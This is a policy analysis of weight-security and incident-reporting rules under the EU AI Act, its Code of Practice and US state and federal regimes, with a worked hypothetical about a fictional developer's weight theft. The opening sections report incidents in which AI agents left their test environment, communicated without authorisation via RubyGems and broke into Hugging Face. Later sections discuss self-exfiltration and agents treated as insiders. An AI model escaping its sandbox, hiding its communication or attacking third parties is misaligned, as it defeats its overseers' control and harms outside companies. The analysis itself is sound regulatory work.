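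OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public site where programmers share code. Soares writes that the Act required a report and that the Commission has admitted it did not receive one. According to etailment, a German trade site, OpenAI's agents were thought to have used RubyGems to communicate before the Hugging Face break-in. A report in May might therefore have led the AI Office to ask about the agents' behaviour two months before the break-in.

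It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for this omission. Its power to fine began on 2 August, and OpenAI could argue that this power does not cover a deadline that passed in the spring. The Commission could answer that the duty to report had applied to new models since August 2025.

In November the commissioner responsible for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, according to ECO. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This weakens any deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident, because a company that monitors its agents poorly finds out later and can report later without missing it. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to notice its earliest case.

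### The information requests of August and November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while a legal briefing carried by Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. The later date may come from Virkkunen's public confirmation, which Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates to 29 August.

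One set of requests dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these requests mainly concerned how developers reduce risks, "to prevent humans or AI from stealing the model". The Commission wanted to check the cybersecurity of the models and the protection of the buildings and machines that hold them. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, how companies handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. A separate set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

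Virkkunen's phrase matches the Code, which treats AI models as insiders. The AI Office can now compare a signatory's answers with the Security Goal in its Model Report, and it can ask companies that never signed the same questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, confirms that providers with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which contains the security duty.

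The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In August Virkkunen said she had not written to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. By October she was telling reporters that the requests had gone to all the major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The Swiss financial news site cash.ch named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October.

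On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. "Investigating" was probably too strong a word, because the topics in the October coverage (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) were the same as in August, and nearly four weeks later Virkkunen still described an investigation as something the Commission could start.

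The Commission asked about the incidents specifically on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it put these questions to OpenAI and Anthropic:

- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had also had incidents, but she did not mention any similar questions being put to them. By then, all the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

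### What a "simple" request obliges a company to do

According to Mätzler, the August letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could suggest that a company was free to ignore them. The Mondaq briefing explains that, for some AI *systems*, the Act does not require a company to answer a simple request, but the company can be fined if it answers and misleads the regulator.

A different provision, Article 91, covers general-purpose *models* and lets the Commission require documents and any further information needed to show compliance with the duties on them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines. The Mondaq briefing describes these requests as binding and says a company that ignores one risks a fine. Euractiv, however, says the Commission sends a second request before fining a company for not responding.

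So "simple" most likely describes the form of the letter, and the companies did have to answer. They can also be fined for incomplete or misleading information. That makes the November question about the number of incidents awkward for a company that does not know everything its agents have done. Such a company would be safer explaining how it searched its records and what it may have missed than giving a single confident figure.

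### The Commission's next steps

| Step | What the Commission can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | Sent in August and November |
| Model evaluation | Test the model itself if the information is not enough | None announced; the Commission was building its own secure test environments |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None announced; a ban was not under discussion in October |
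| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | None; no finding of an infringement |

The Commission's statements have so far been more forceful than its actions. In September, according to etailment, a spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. ZDFheute's October article *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* says any proceedings are likely to take months or even years, and that the largest possible fine for OpenAI would be just under EUR 400 million, based on the company's 2025 figures.

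ZDFheute also reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the most important models itself, waited months for access because the American government briefly stopped exports. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects how the EU enforces its rules. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the responsible unit in the AI Office needs many more people and more technical expertise.

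The power to recall a model would have been of little use against the July attack, because a regulator cannot take a model off the market if it was never on sale. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Pandit told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model responsible and moved on to another. He suggests checking whether signatories keep their promises under the Code and clarifying which measures the Commission could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the problem.

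### Whether the AI Act applies to models still under test

To fine anyone over the July attack, the Commission must first show that the Act applied to the models involved. Lawyers began arguing about this in the summer, and Euronews brought the dispute to wider attention in October.

The case against the Commission rests on the Act's wording. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and concludes that the attack probably did not have to be reported under the Act. Huxiu's essay reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market, meaning they supply it in the EU for the first time. These definitions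 suggest that the duties to protect a model and report incidents begin with its release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on sale.

The other side has several arguments, of uneven strength.

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available in Europe. If it was already on the market at the time, OpenAI could hardly claim to have been testing it before release. But DW reports that GPT-5.6 had launched only that month, so the argument depends on the exact dates. The argument also doesn't bring the internal-only model under the EU rules.

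The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials that companies run outside a laboratory to collect data. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the fact that they attacked a working company is a weaker argument against the exemption than it looks.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. This interpretation makes practical sense, but neither Article 2(8) nor the definitions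 contain a rule that an accident ends the exemption for testing.

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This would cover a model in testing even if it never escaped, as long as its developer eventually releases it. But it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the rules do not apply during testing.

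Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that a model they never release is out of scope. Recital 97 of the Act offers some support. Under that recital, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that writes the code for a commercial product, or helps to train its own successor, may not qualify.

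The Commission's best argument about the July attack probably rests on the released model, but only the argument that the duties cover a model's whole life would do much to protect weights. If a spy copied an unreleased model's weights, the official's rule would not apply unless the copy affected the EU market, and by then a duty to prevent the theft would come too late. If the exemption covers models until release, Article 55 gives no legal protection to the weights most attractive to thieves, and a model that a company never sells might remain unprotected indefinitely.

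The dispute matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Code commits them to protecting a model during development as well. But the Code itself carries no fines, so either company could still raise the exemption in court.

The Commission's most recent statement is closer to the broader view. According to Alto Adige's *Virkkunen, 'pronti a usare poteri AI Act per modelli avanzati'*, Virkkunen said on 1 December, after a meeting of EU ministers, that providers must not continue to develop, sell or use a model with unacceptable systemic risk, and that the Commission would use its enforcement powers in full. The news agency that supplied the item, ANSA, marked it as cancelled, so it is weak evidence of the Commission's legal position. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and nothing public suggests that the Commission has chosen between its two explanations.

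### California and the question of incident reports

California's SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it covers a developer from the start of training, so it could apply to OpenAI's internal-only model. Huxiu's essay notes that Illinois's law also lists development among the activities it covers, although the main disclosure duties in both states begin when a model goes into use.

SB 53 may still not have required a report. Nobody appears to have died or been injured in any of the intrusions, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's report of 26 August lists unauthorised communication among the behaviours it found. California could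 argue that agents that communicated without authorisation and then attacked another company fit this description. OpenAI could reply that breaking a rule does not amount to deception.

If the attack qualified as a reportable incident under SB 53, OpenAI's report was due by 5 August, 15 days after it announced its models' role. Anthropic's cases less clearly qualify, because a third party had left internet access open by mistake and the models did not need to deceive anyone to use it. No report by either company appears to be public, but either may have filed one, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

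A developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, so the state could ask whether OpenAI had implemented the sandboxes that its framework describes. The Attorney General's November lawsuit does not appear to allege that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. Virkkunen cited the investigations by American states when she described what the Commission might do next.

The same attack in 2027 would raise the same question in New York and Illinois, with less time to answer it.

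### The federal response

Federal law imposed no general duty on developers to report attacks by their models, so agencies depended largely on what the companies and the victims chose to tell them. The European Digital SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from the company responsible for it. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory incident reporting, according to The Straits Times.

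Two federal inquiries became public in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate inquiry can put a company's conduct on record but cannot fine the company. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed the other, an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, which could include a company's overstatements of its security. Neither inquiry appears to have produced public findings on how the companies protect their weights.

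The government's security agencies had already been involved with one of the models, GPT-5.6, whose launch OpenAI delayed at the government's request, according to DW. Officials were considering the dangers of releasing the model, but the attack came from a company's internal test. No agency appears to have issued new requirements for such tests since July. The companies made the main changes themselves, through their own policies and the voluntary White House Accord.

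Hugging Face's report to law enforcement has led to no publicly known charges. According to Huxiu's essay, a person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But computer crime laws generally punish people who break in on purpose, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors are better equipped to pursue a human insider. Mediafax's *UE trebuie să-și regândească securitatea în era marilor companii tech* reported on 9 November that American authorities had arrested a former OpenAI engineer on espionage-related charges, but did not say whether the case involved model weights.

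## One provider under all the regimes: what they require in common and where they differ

The 2026 intrusions tested only parts of each regime, because none of the agents appears to have taken any weights. A hypothetical company can show how the rules would work together if someone stole a model's weights.

Larkmoor is a fictional AI developer with offices in San Francisco and Berlin. It sells access to one large model over the internet, in the EU and across the United States, and keeps the weights private. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Pentagon is a customer and runs its own copy of the model on a closed network.

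Larkmoor also publishes a safety framework, which it uses to comply with the state laws. The framework is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the weights. In it, Larkmoor promises to require two people to approve each request for access, to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and to plant decoy weights to reveal intruders.

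These facts bring Larkmoor under every regime. Its training run was 30 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and three times the threshold in the state laws. Its revenue is four times the $500 million that makes a frontier developer "large". New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), so having customers there probably brings Larkmoor under it.

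The example is set in 2028, when Illinois's framework and audit duties have begun. It assumes that the text of the laws has not changed since December 2026 and that the Pentagon has not yet put its AI security rules into contracts. It also assumes that nobody can download a better model than Larkmoor's, because Commitment 6 of the Code would no longer apply if they could.

### The rules side by side

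| Question | EU Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois | Federal guidance and Pentagon contracts | Larkmoor's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to be stopped | Ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million; insiders; any other attackers the company expects | None named | NSA: left to each organisation. Pentagon: the top tier must resemble protection for national security systems | Criminal groups, corporate spies, staff without access to the weights |
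| Weights covered | Every version, from training until publication or deletion | "Unreleased" weights of models above 10^26 operations | NSA: weights that an organisation runs itself. Pentagon: AI that it buys | The company's most capable models |
| Named controls | 25 objectives with controls; substitutes allowed | None | NSA: two-person control, encryption, isolated storage. Pentagon: not yet written | Two-person approval, limit on outgoing data, decoys |
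| Insiders and self-exfiltration | Both named; background checks and sandboxes | "Internal parties"; unclear whether this includes models | NSA: two-person control, sandboxes. NIST's draft: AI agents count as insiders | Two-person approval; nothing on models |
| Physical security | Restricted entry to data centres, regular inspections | None named | NSA: protection against eavesdropping. Pentagon: physical standards planned | Nothing promised |
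| Outside review | Regular reviews, if the company's own expertise is inadequate | Illinois: yearly audit. Others: none | NSA: outside experts test systems before use. Pentagon: possible certification | Nothing promised |
| What is published | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and a report on each new model; in Illinois also the redacted audit | Nothing | The framework |
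| What the regulator sees | The full framework and Model Report | The published documents, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | NSA: nothing. Pentagon: whatever the contract requires | Nothing extra |

If Larkmoor adds a control to its public framework, three attorneys general can penalise it for dropping that control without first changing the framework, and an Illinois auditor will check the control every year. If Larkmoor describes the control only in its Model Report, only the AI Office will see it. Larkmoor therefore has a reason to describe its security most fully to the AI Office and keep the public framework short, although New York's requirement to describe security "in detail" limits how short it can be.

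New York also requires a large developer to register by filing a disclosure statement, which must list three contacts and, for a privately held company like Larkmoor, everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The company renews it every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar statement every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Officials can use the statement to find out whom to call after a theft and whether a foreign government's investment fund owns a large part of the company, though registration does not protect any weights.

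### A single security programme

The Code and the American guidance share most of their basic controls, so running a separate programme for each regime would waste money. The table below combines the controls from all the regimes into one programme for Larkmoor. The last column marks the controls that appear in only one regime.

| Part of the programme | Controls in two or more regimes | Controls in one regime only |
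|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, with keys in tamper-resistant hardware | **Code:** registry of all copies; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. **NSA:** archived copies kept apart from their keys; a separate, highly restricted storage zone; irretrievable deletion of leftover copies. **Own framework:** decoy weights |
| Access | Multi-factor login; few people with direct access; two-person approval; limits on what software can send out | **Code:** check of the access list every six months. **NSA:** dedicated workstations for administrators |
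| Running the model | Sandboxes; confidential computing; checks on every request, even inside the network | **Code:** decryption only into memory that loses its contents without power. **NSA:** unneeded hardware connections switched off |
| Staff | Security training | **Code:** background checks; integrity tests |
| Buildings | Restricted entry | **Code:** inspections for unauthorised people and devices. **NSA:** protection against eavesdropping on signals from the machines |
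| Detection and testing | Intrusion detection; response team; simulated attacks; outside security experts | **Code:** bug bounties; a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws. **NSA:** a way to cut all incoming connections in an emergency. **Illinois:** yearly audit against the framework |
| Software, data and methods | Software updates; checks on training data | **Code:** email filtering; rules on removable drives. **NSA:** inspection of outside models before use. **Pentagon:** protection for training methods |

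Half of the 22 controls in the last column come from the Code, and eight come from the NSA. The split would look different for a company with a longer framework, such as OpenAI or Google, whose frameworks both mention background checks or staff screening. Some entries in the middle column rest on drafts or plans. Confidential computing counts as shared only because NIST's draft recommends it, and restricted entry only because the Pentagon's physical standards will almost certainly include it.

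Shared controls can still differ in detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for companies to keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built into a server. The NSA recommends a hardware security module, which is usually a separate device that serves many machines. Larkmoor could hold its master keys in the separate device and use the chips to check each server before releasing a key to it. If it used only the separate device, it would have to justify the substitution to the AI Office. That should be easy, since both are meant to stop an intruder from copying the keys.

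Larkmoor could save money by hiring one firm for both the Illinois audit and the outside security review in the Code. Both require the firm to be financially independent of Larkmoor, and the Code also excludes reviewers who depend on it operationally or through its management. But the firm would need two kinds of staff, because an auditor checks whether Larkmoor kept its promises and a security reviewer tries to break in.

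Even the whole programme would fall short of RAND's list for SL4, since it includes neither a hardware limit on outgoing data nor four independent layers of defence.

### A theft in which nobody is hurt

On 6 March 2028 Larkmoor discovers that a criminal group has copied its weights. The group bribed a contractor, and only one person, instead of two, approved his request for access. An engineer had switched off the limit on outgoing data during a repair in January and never switched it back on. The thieves took no customer data or defence information, and nobody has been injured.

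| Regime | Whom Larkmoor must tell | Deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 11 March | $60 million |
| California | Nobody | None | $2 million |
| New York | Nobody | None | $4 million |
| Illinois | Nobody | None | $4 million |
| Pentagon contract | Nobody, unless the theft affected protected defence information | 9 March if it did | Loss of the contract; triple damages for false claims about security |
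| NSA guidance | Nobody | None | None |
| Own framework | Nobody, because it makes no promise to report | None | None, apart from the state penalties |

The EU deadline is five days after Larkmoor learns that its model is involved, which in 2028 falls on a Saturday. The Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines and only "days" for this one, so the weekend probably counts and Larkmoor should report by Friday. It must then send regular updates until it has resolved the incident. Larkmoor cannot retrieve the stolen copy, but the Code's definition of "resolved" requires it to repair the harm only "if possible", so it could close the incident once it had fixed its security and dealt with the remaining risk.

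The maximum EU fine is $60 million (3% of $2 billion), well above the alternative limit of EUR 15 million. Leaving a safeguard off for two months would be strong evidence of the negligence the Commission has to show.

Larkmoor's silence breaks no reporting rule in the states, because all three count a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. It can be penalised only for its broken promises, which were two-person approval and the limit on outgoing data. If each counts as one violation, the arithmetic is:

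- California: 2 × $1 million = $2 million
- New York: $1 million for the first + $3 million for the second = $4 million
- Illinois: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million.

The total is $10 million, or 0.5% of Larkmoor's revenue and a sixth of the maximum EU fine. A state that counted every day as a separate violation could claim much more. Reaching the EU maximum of $60 million would take 60 violations in California or 21 in New York. New York's act lets a company argue that someone else, such as the thief, is responsible for the harm, but that would help little here because the penalty is for Larkmoor's own failures.

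Vaguer promises would have protected Larkmoor from most of these state penalties but not from the EU fine, because the Act itself requires adequate protection.

A false statement to the Pentagon about security could lead to larger penalties than the theft itself. Suppose Larkmoor's contract is worth $50 million and the company knowingly misrepresented its security to win it. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, triple damages would come to $150 million, more than the maximum EU and state penalties combined.

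The Code could also have consequences for Larkmoor beyond the fine. After the theft, Larkmoor would have to reconsider whether the systemic risks were still acceptable, update its Model Report if they were not, and possibly delay its next model until it had repaired its defences. Withdrawing the current model from sale would do nothing about the stolen copy.

Under these rules, Larkmoor, an American company, would have to report the theft of its weights to an office in Brussels but not to any American authority. It would still be wise to call the FBI. A whistleblower might still tell California about the broken promises.

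### State attackers

All the regimes allow Larkmoor to defend against foreign states, but it has to describe its attackers in several documents, which regulators may compare. Its public framework leaves states out. The Code also allows this omission unless the company expects a state to attack it, but a company that supplies the Pentagon would struggle to tell the AI Office that it expects no such attack.

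Larkmoor could try to separate the two markets by guarding the Pentagon's copy against spies and its commercial copies against criminals. That fails if the copies hold the same weights, because a spy will take whichever is easier to reach. It makes more sense if the Pentagon's version has had extra training on military data. A thief who took the commercial version would miss what that training added, but would still have the general model.

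Larkmoor's simplest course is to set a single security goal that covers attacks by nation-states and to admit how far it is from meeting that goal. It could do this in the confidential Model Report. Claiming in the public framework that it can stop foreign intelligence services would be risky, because all three US state laws penalise misleading statements.

### Publishing and keeping secrets

The public documents are easy to reconcile, because the state laws and the Code both let a company leave out details that would weaken its security if published. Larkmoor could disclose that it limits the rate of outgoing data but withhold the exact limit, which would help a thief plan to copy data slowly enough to go unnoticed.

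The confidential documents are harder to reconcile. The Model Report has to cover developments that change the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, new architectures, and techniques that make it easier to train a model across several sites. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture, which a thief needs to run stolen weights. The Pentagon's planned rules are meant to protect the "methods and algorithms" behind the AI it buys. Larkmoor may therefore have to describe to the AI Office some of the techniques that the Pentagon wants kept secret.

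EU law requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential, and the Code allows companies to send the report through a secure channel. Larkmoor can also limit what it sends, because the Code calls for only a summary of a new architecture's characteristics. It could say that a technique halves the cost of training without explaining how. But each office that receives the full report is another place where spies could obtain it.

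The states differ slightly in how they treat the reports they receive. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing an incident report to another part of government, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's office "may consider" those risks. A company that can choose how much detail to include would have more reason to be brief in New York.

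### Redactions for national security

Larkmoor can withhold more from the public than from the AI Office. In its American documents, it may redact anything necessary to protect national security, and it initially decides for itself what qualifies. In the Model Report, the Code permits redactions only if national security laws require them. A confidentiality clause in the Pentagon contract is probably not enough, unless a law on classified information backs it. The Code allows no redactions in the safety framework sent to the AI Office. Larkmoor should therefore keep sensitive details about its defences against spies out of the framework and put them in the Model Report, where it can redact them if the law requires.

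Incident reports are the most awkward case. The Code lets a signatory redact them to comply with other EU law but does not mention American law. Suppose the thieves had taken the Pentagon's version of the model, and explaining how they got in would reveal classified details of its defences. Larkmoor would have to report the chain of events to the AI Office within five days, but American law would forbid it to include those details.

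The Code calls for information only to the best of the company's knowledge and in a level of detail appropriate to the incident, and it allows delays in "exceptional circumstances". Larkmoor could send a short report on time, mark what it had left out and ask the Pentagon what more it could disclose. Whether the AI Office would accept this is untested.

In the United States, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's act has no such clause, so Larkmoor would have to rely on its right to redact, or on the general rule that federal law prevails over state law. The Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to the unredacted documents, but an auditor without a security clearance still could not lawfully read classified material.

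### Checks on staff

Larkmoor cannot run the Code's background checks the same way everywhere. EU data-protection law lets employers process criminal conviction records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. California employers generally cannot ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. Refusing to hire people from countries with active spy services would be a crude substitute for these checks, and often illegal because US law generally forbids discrimination by national origin.

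The Code does not override these laws, and it allows a substitute control that achieves the same objective. In Berlin, Larkmoor could check identity, references and past employment, and limit staff there to tools that let them work on the model without reading its weights. It would then explain the substitution in its Model Report. The Code's integrity tests raise a similar problem, because a staged offer of a bribe might be lawful in one country and breach labour law in another.

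Monitoring staff can also conflict with protecting whistleblowers. The intrusion-detection tools that the Code asks for may record who opened a file or wrote to whom. If they also show the security team who uses the internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires, the channel is not anonymous. Larkmoor could hire an outside firm to run the channel, so that staff could use it from their own devices. But the company would not monitor that channel, so the thieves in the example could have used it to send out documents. It would need a file size limit that allows a written complaint but not a copy of the weights.

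### Publishing the weights

If Larkmoor published the model's weights a year later, its duty to guard them would end under the Code and probably under the state laws. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as an example of a safety measure, but it also mentions publishing them as one way to give outside evaluators access to a model.

The Pentagon might object because anyone could study the published model for weaknesses and then exploit them in the military's version, even if that version had extra training. Nothing in the state laws or the Code would give the Pentagon a veto, so it would need one in its contract. Larkmoor would also have to keep guarding the military version.

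If another company published a model better than Larkmoor's, Commitment 6 would lapse for Larkmoor's model, but three states would still require Larkmoor to keep the two-person approvals, the data limit and the decoys. Before removing these controls from its framework, Larkmoor would have to check that the Pentagon contract did not also require them.

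## Which regime providers are likely to build to

A company in Larkmoor's position has to satisfy every regime at once, but it will probably design its security around one text and check the result against the others. Its working benchmark is that text together with the level of protection that regulators, auditors and customers come to expect. For companies that sell in Europe, the text is most likely to be the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a weaker guide to how strong the protection should be, because its minimum doesn't require protection against foreign states. For that, developers and outside experts mostly use RAND's security levels.

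### One document for several regimes

Compliance documents are the best public evidence of which rules companies work from. At least three developers have each written a single document with more than one regime in mind.

| Developer | Document | Use in California | Use in the EU | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Framework under SB 53 | Public summary of its safety framework under the Code | Preparedness Framework |
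| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Framework under SB 53 | "Other regulatory requirements", which it does not name | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, updated June 2026 | Framework under SB 53 | Uses some of the Code's terminology | None apparent |

OpenAI took much of its document's structure from the Code. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the risks each regime covers. California's list includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own, while the Code's includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the Code's four categories, including manipulation, and adds California's list of crimes to its definition of losing control of a model. It also adopts the Code's six-monthly review of Model Reports, with the same exceptions. It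 uses California's figures for severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and 30-day deadline for publishing material changes.

California can penalise OpenAI for dropping a control that the company adopted to satisfy the AI Office, so part of the Code is enforceable in the United States.

Writing one document for more than one regime can also weaken it if the company follows the narrower rule. OpenAI applies its framework's risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, whereas the Code's security commitment begins during development. The full version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may go further.

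Anthropic's compliance framework looks closer to California's law. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, a list that omits manipulation. Timing may explain this, since SB 53 took effect less than two weeks after publication and the Commission could not impose fines until the following August.

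xAI's wording changed as that date approached. xAI (2025) stated in December that its framework complied with California's law. In the June version, xAI (2026) credits the Code's safety chapter for some of its terms. Borrowed terms are weak evidence of how a company guards its weights, but they suggest which text its compliance staff had open.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found a similar pattern across the industry. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The deadlines have evidently led companies to write more down, but it is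 much harder to tell whether they have affected what companies build.

### METR's model framework

A company without a large compliance department could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, with blanks to fill in. METR based the version of 13 August 2025 mainly on the Code's safety chapter. On 18 November it added California's requirements, including reports on risks from internal use, and a key showing which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or neither.

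The August version's security section follows the Code closely. It has a Security Goal with the Code's groups of attackers, the exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one, and the five groups of objectives in Appendix 4.

The Code does not prescribe how strong security must be for each level of capability, so METR used RAND's scale for that. In August it called for SL3 before a company develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself or help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. For models that speed up AI research, it changed its answer between the two versions:

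- August: SL3 or higher for a model that can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours
- November: SL4 or higher for a model that can do the same with projects that take at least 40 hours.

In both versions, a model that more than doubles the speed of researchers' work also reaches the tier. The November version demands much stronger protection, but a company that goes by project length would need it only for a more capable model. In August METR acknowledged that nobody had yet developed security measures for SL4 and above. A company that adopted the November wording and followed it literally would have to wait for those measures before it began developing such a model.

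METR writes that the November version of the template is not state of the art, does not reduce risks to acceptable levels, and is not what METR would recommend if there were no regulations to meet. No developer appears to have announced that it uses the template. It is useful as evidence because informed outsiders, asked to satisfy both regimes in one text, took the outline from the Code, some additions from California and the strength of protection from RAND.

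### Companies outside the Code

The Code also affects companies that refused to sign it. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with it, and private assessors have begun using it to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the policies of eight companies, including three that had not signed (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba). CSET suggested in July 2025 that the Code, as a minimum standard, might indicate which practices would shape expectations worldwide. A statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, apparently from people who helped draft the safety chapter, went further and called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", though drafters can be expected to praise their own work.

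The Code has little hold on a developer that sells nothing in Europe, which answers only to the American rules.

### How much of the Code came from the companies

The Code has less influence if it mostly asks companies to do what they already did. The main evidence on this is a 2025 mapping study by Stelling and colleagues, who matched most measures in the Code's third draft to the public documents of at least five companies.

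This supports the view that the drafters built on existing practice, but it shows only roughly how much. The study covered more than a dozen companies, so a measure could reach the count of five even if most of them had published nothing on the subject. A passage about restricting access to weights also matches a measure on restricting access, however many people can still reach them. Because the study used the third draft, it cannot show how closely the final Commitment 6 followed company practice. Repeating the study now would be less useful, since OpenAI and others have since written documents with the Code in mind.

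In December 2025, METR found that 11 of the 12 company frontier safety policies it compared already covered weight security. The only exception was the policy of the South Korean company Naver. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined also require security measures such as protecting weights. The frameworks differ more on what else to govern.

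Companies also shaped the Code to a significant extent, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which cites an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati titled *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Industry involvement is a fair reason to doubt that the Code is demanding, but it makes the Code easier to adopt, because a company can build to it without replacing its existing systems.

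The Code is therefore most likely to change practices at companies with weaker security. A developer that does not keep a registry of its weights or check who can access them would have to start doing so, while one that already does both would mostly have to document these measures and justify any gaps to the AI Office.

### Developers that aim higher or lower

Developers' own targets for defending against the strongest attackers go beyond the Code's minimum. Google recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams, and Anthropic recommends roughly the same for the whole industry. METR's November template points to SL4 at a comparable stage. All three treat automated research as the point at which theft by a state becomes unacceptable, and all three use RAND's scale to describe the security needed.

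These higher targets are easy to change, and neither Google nor Anthropic needed anyone's permission to change theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic turned its planned defence against states from a commitment into a recommendation. In April, Google raised its recommendation for misuse risks to SL2+, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

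Developers have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, and it can lead them to act sooner than regulation would. No rule required Anthropic to begin its security drive in 2026. But the theft of a company's weights can also harm others. A thief could use the model to attack hospitals, for example, harming the hospitals and their patients. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

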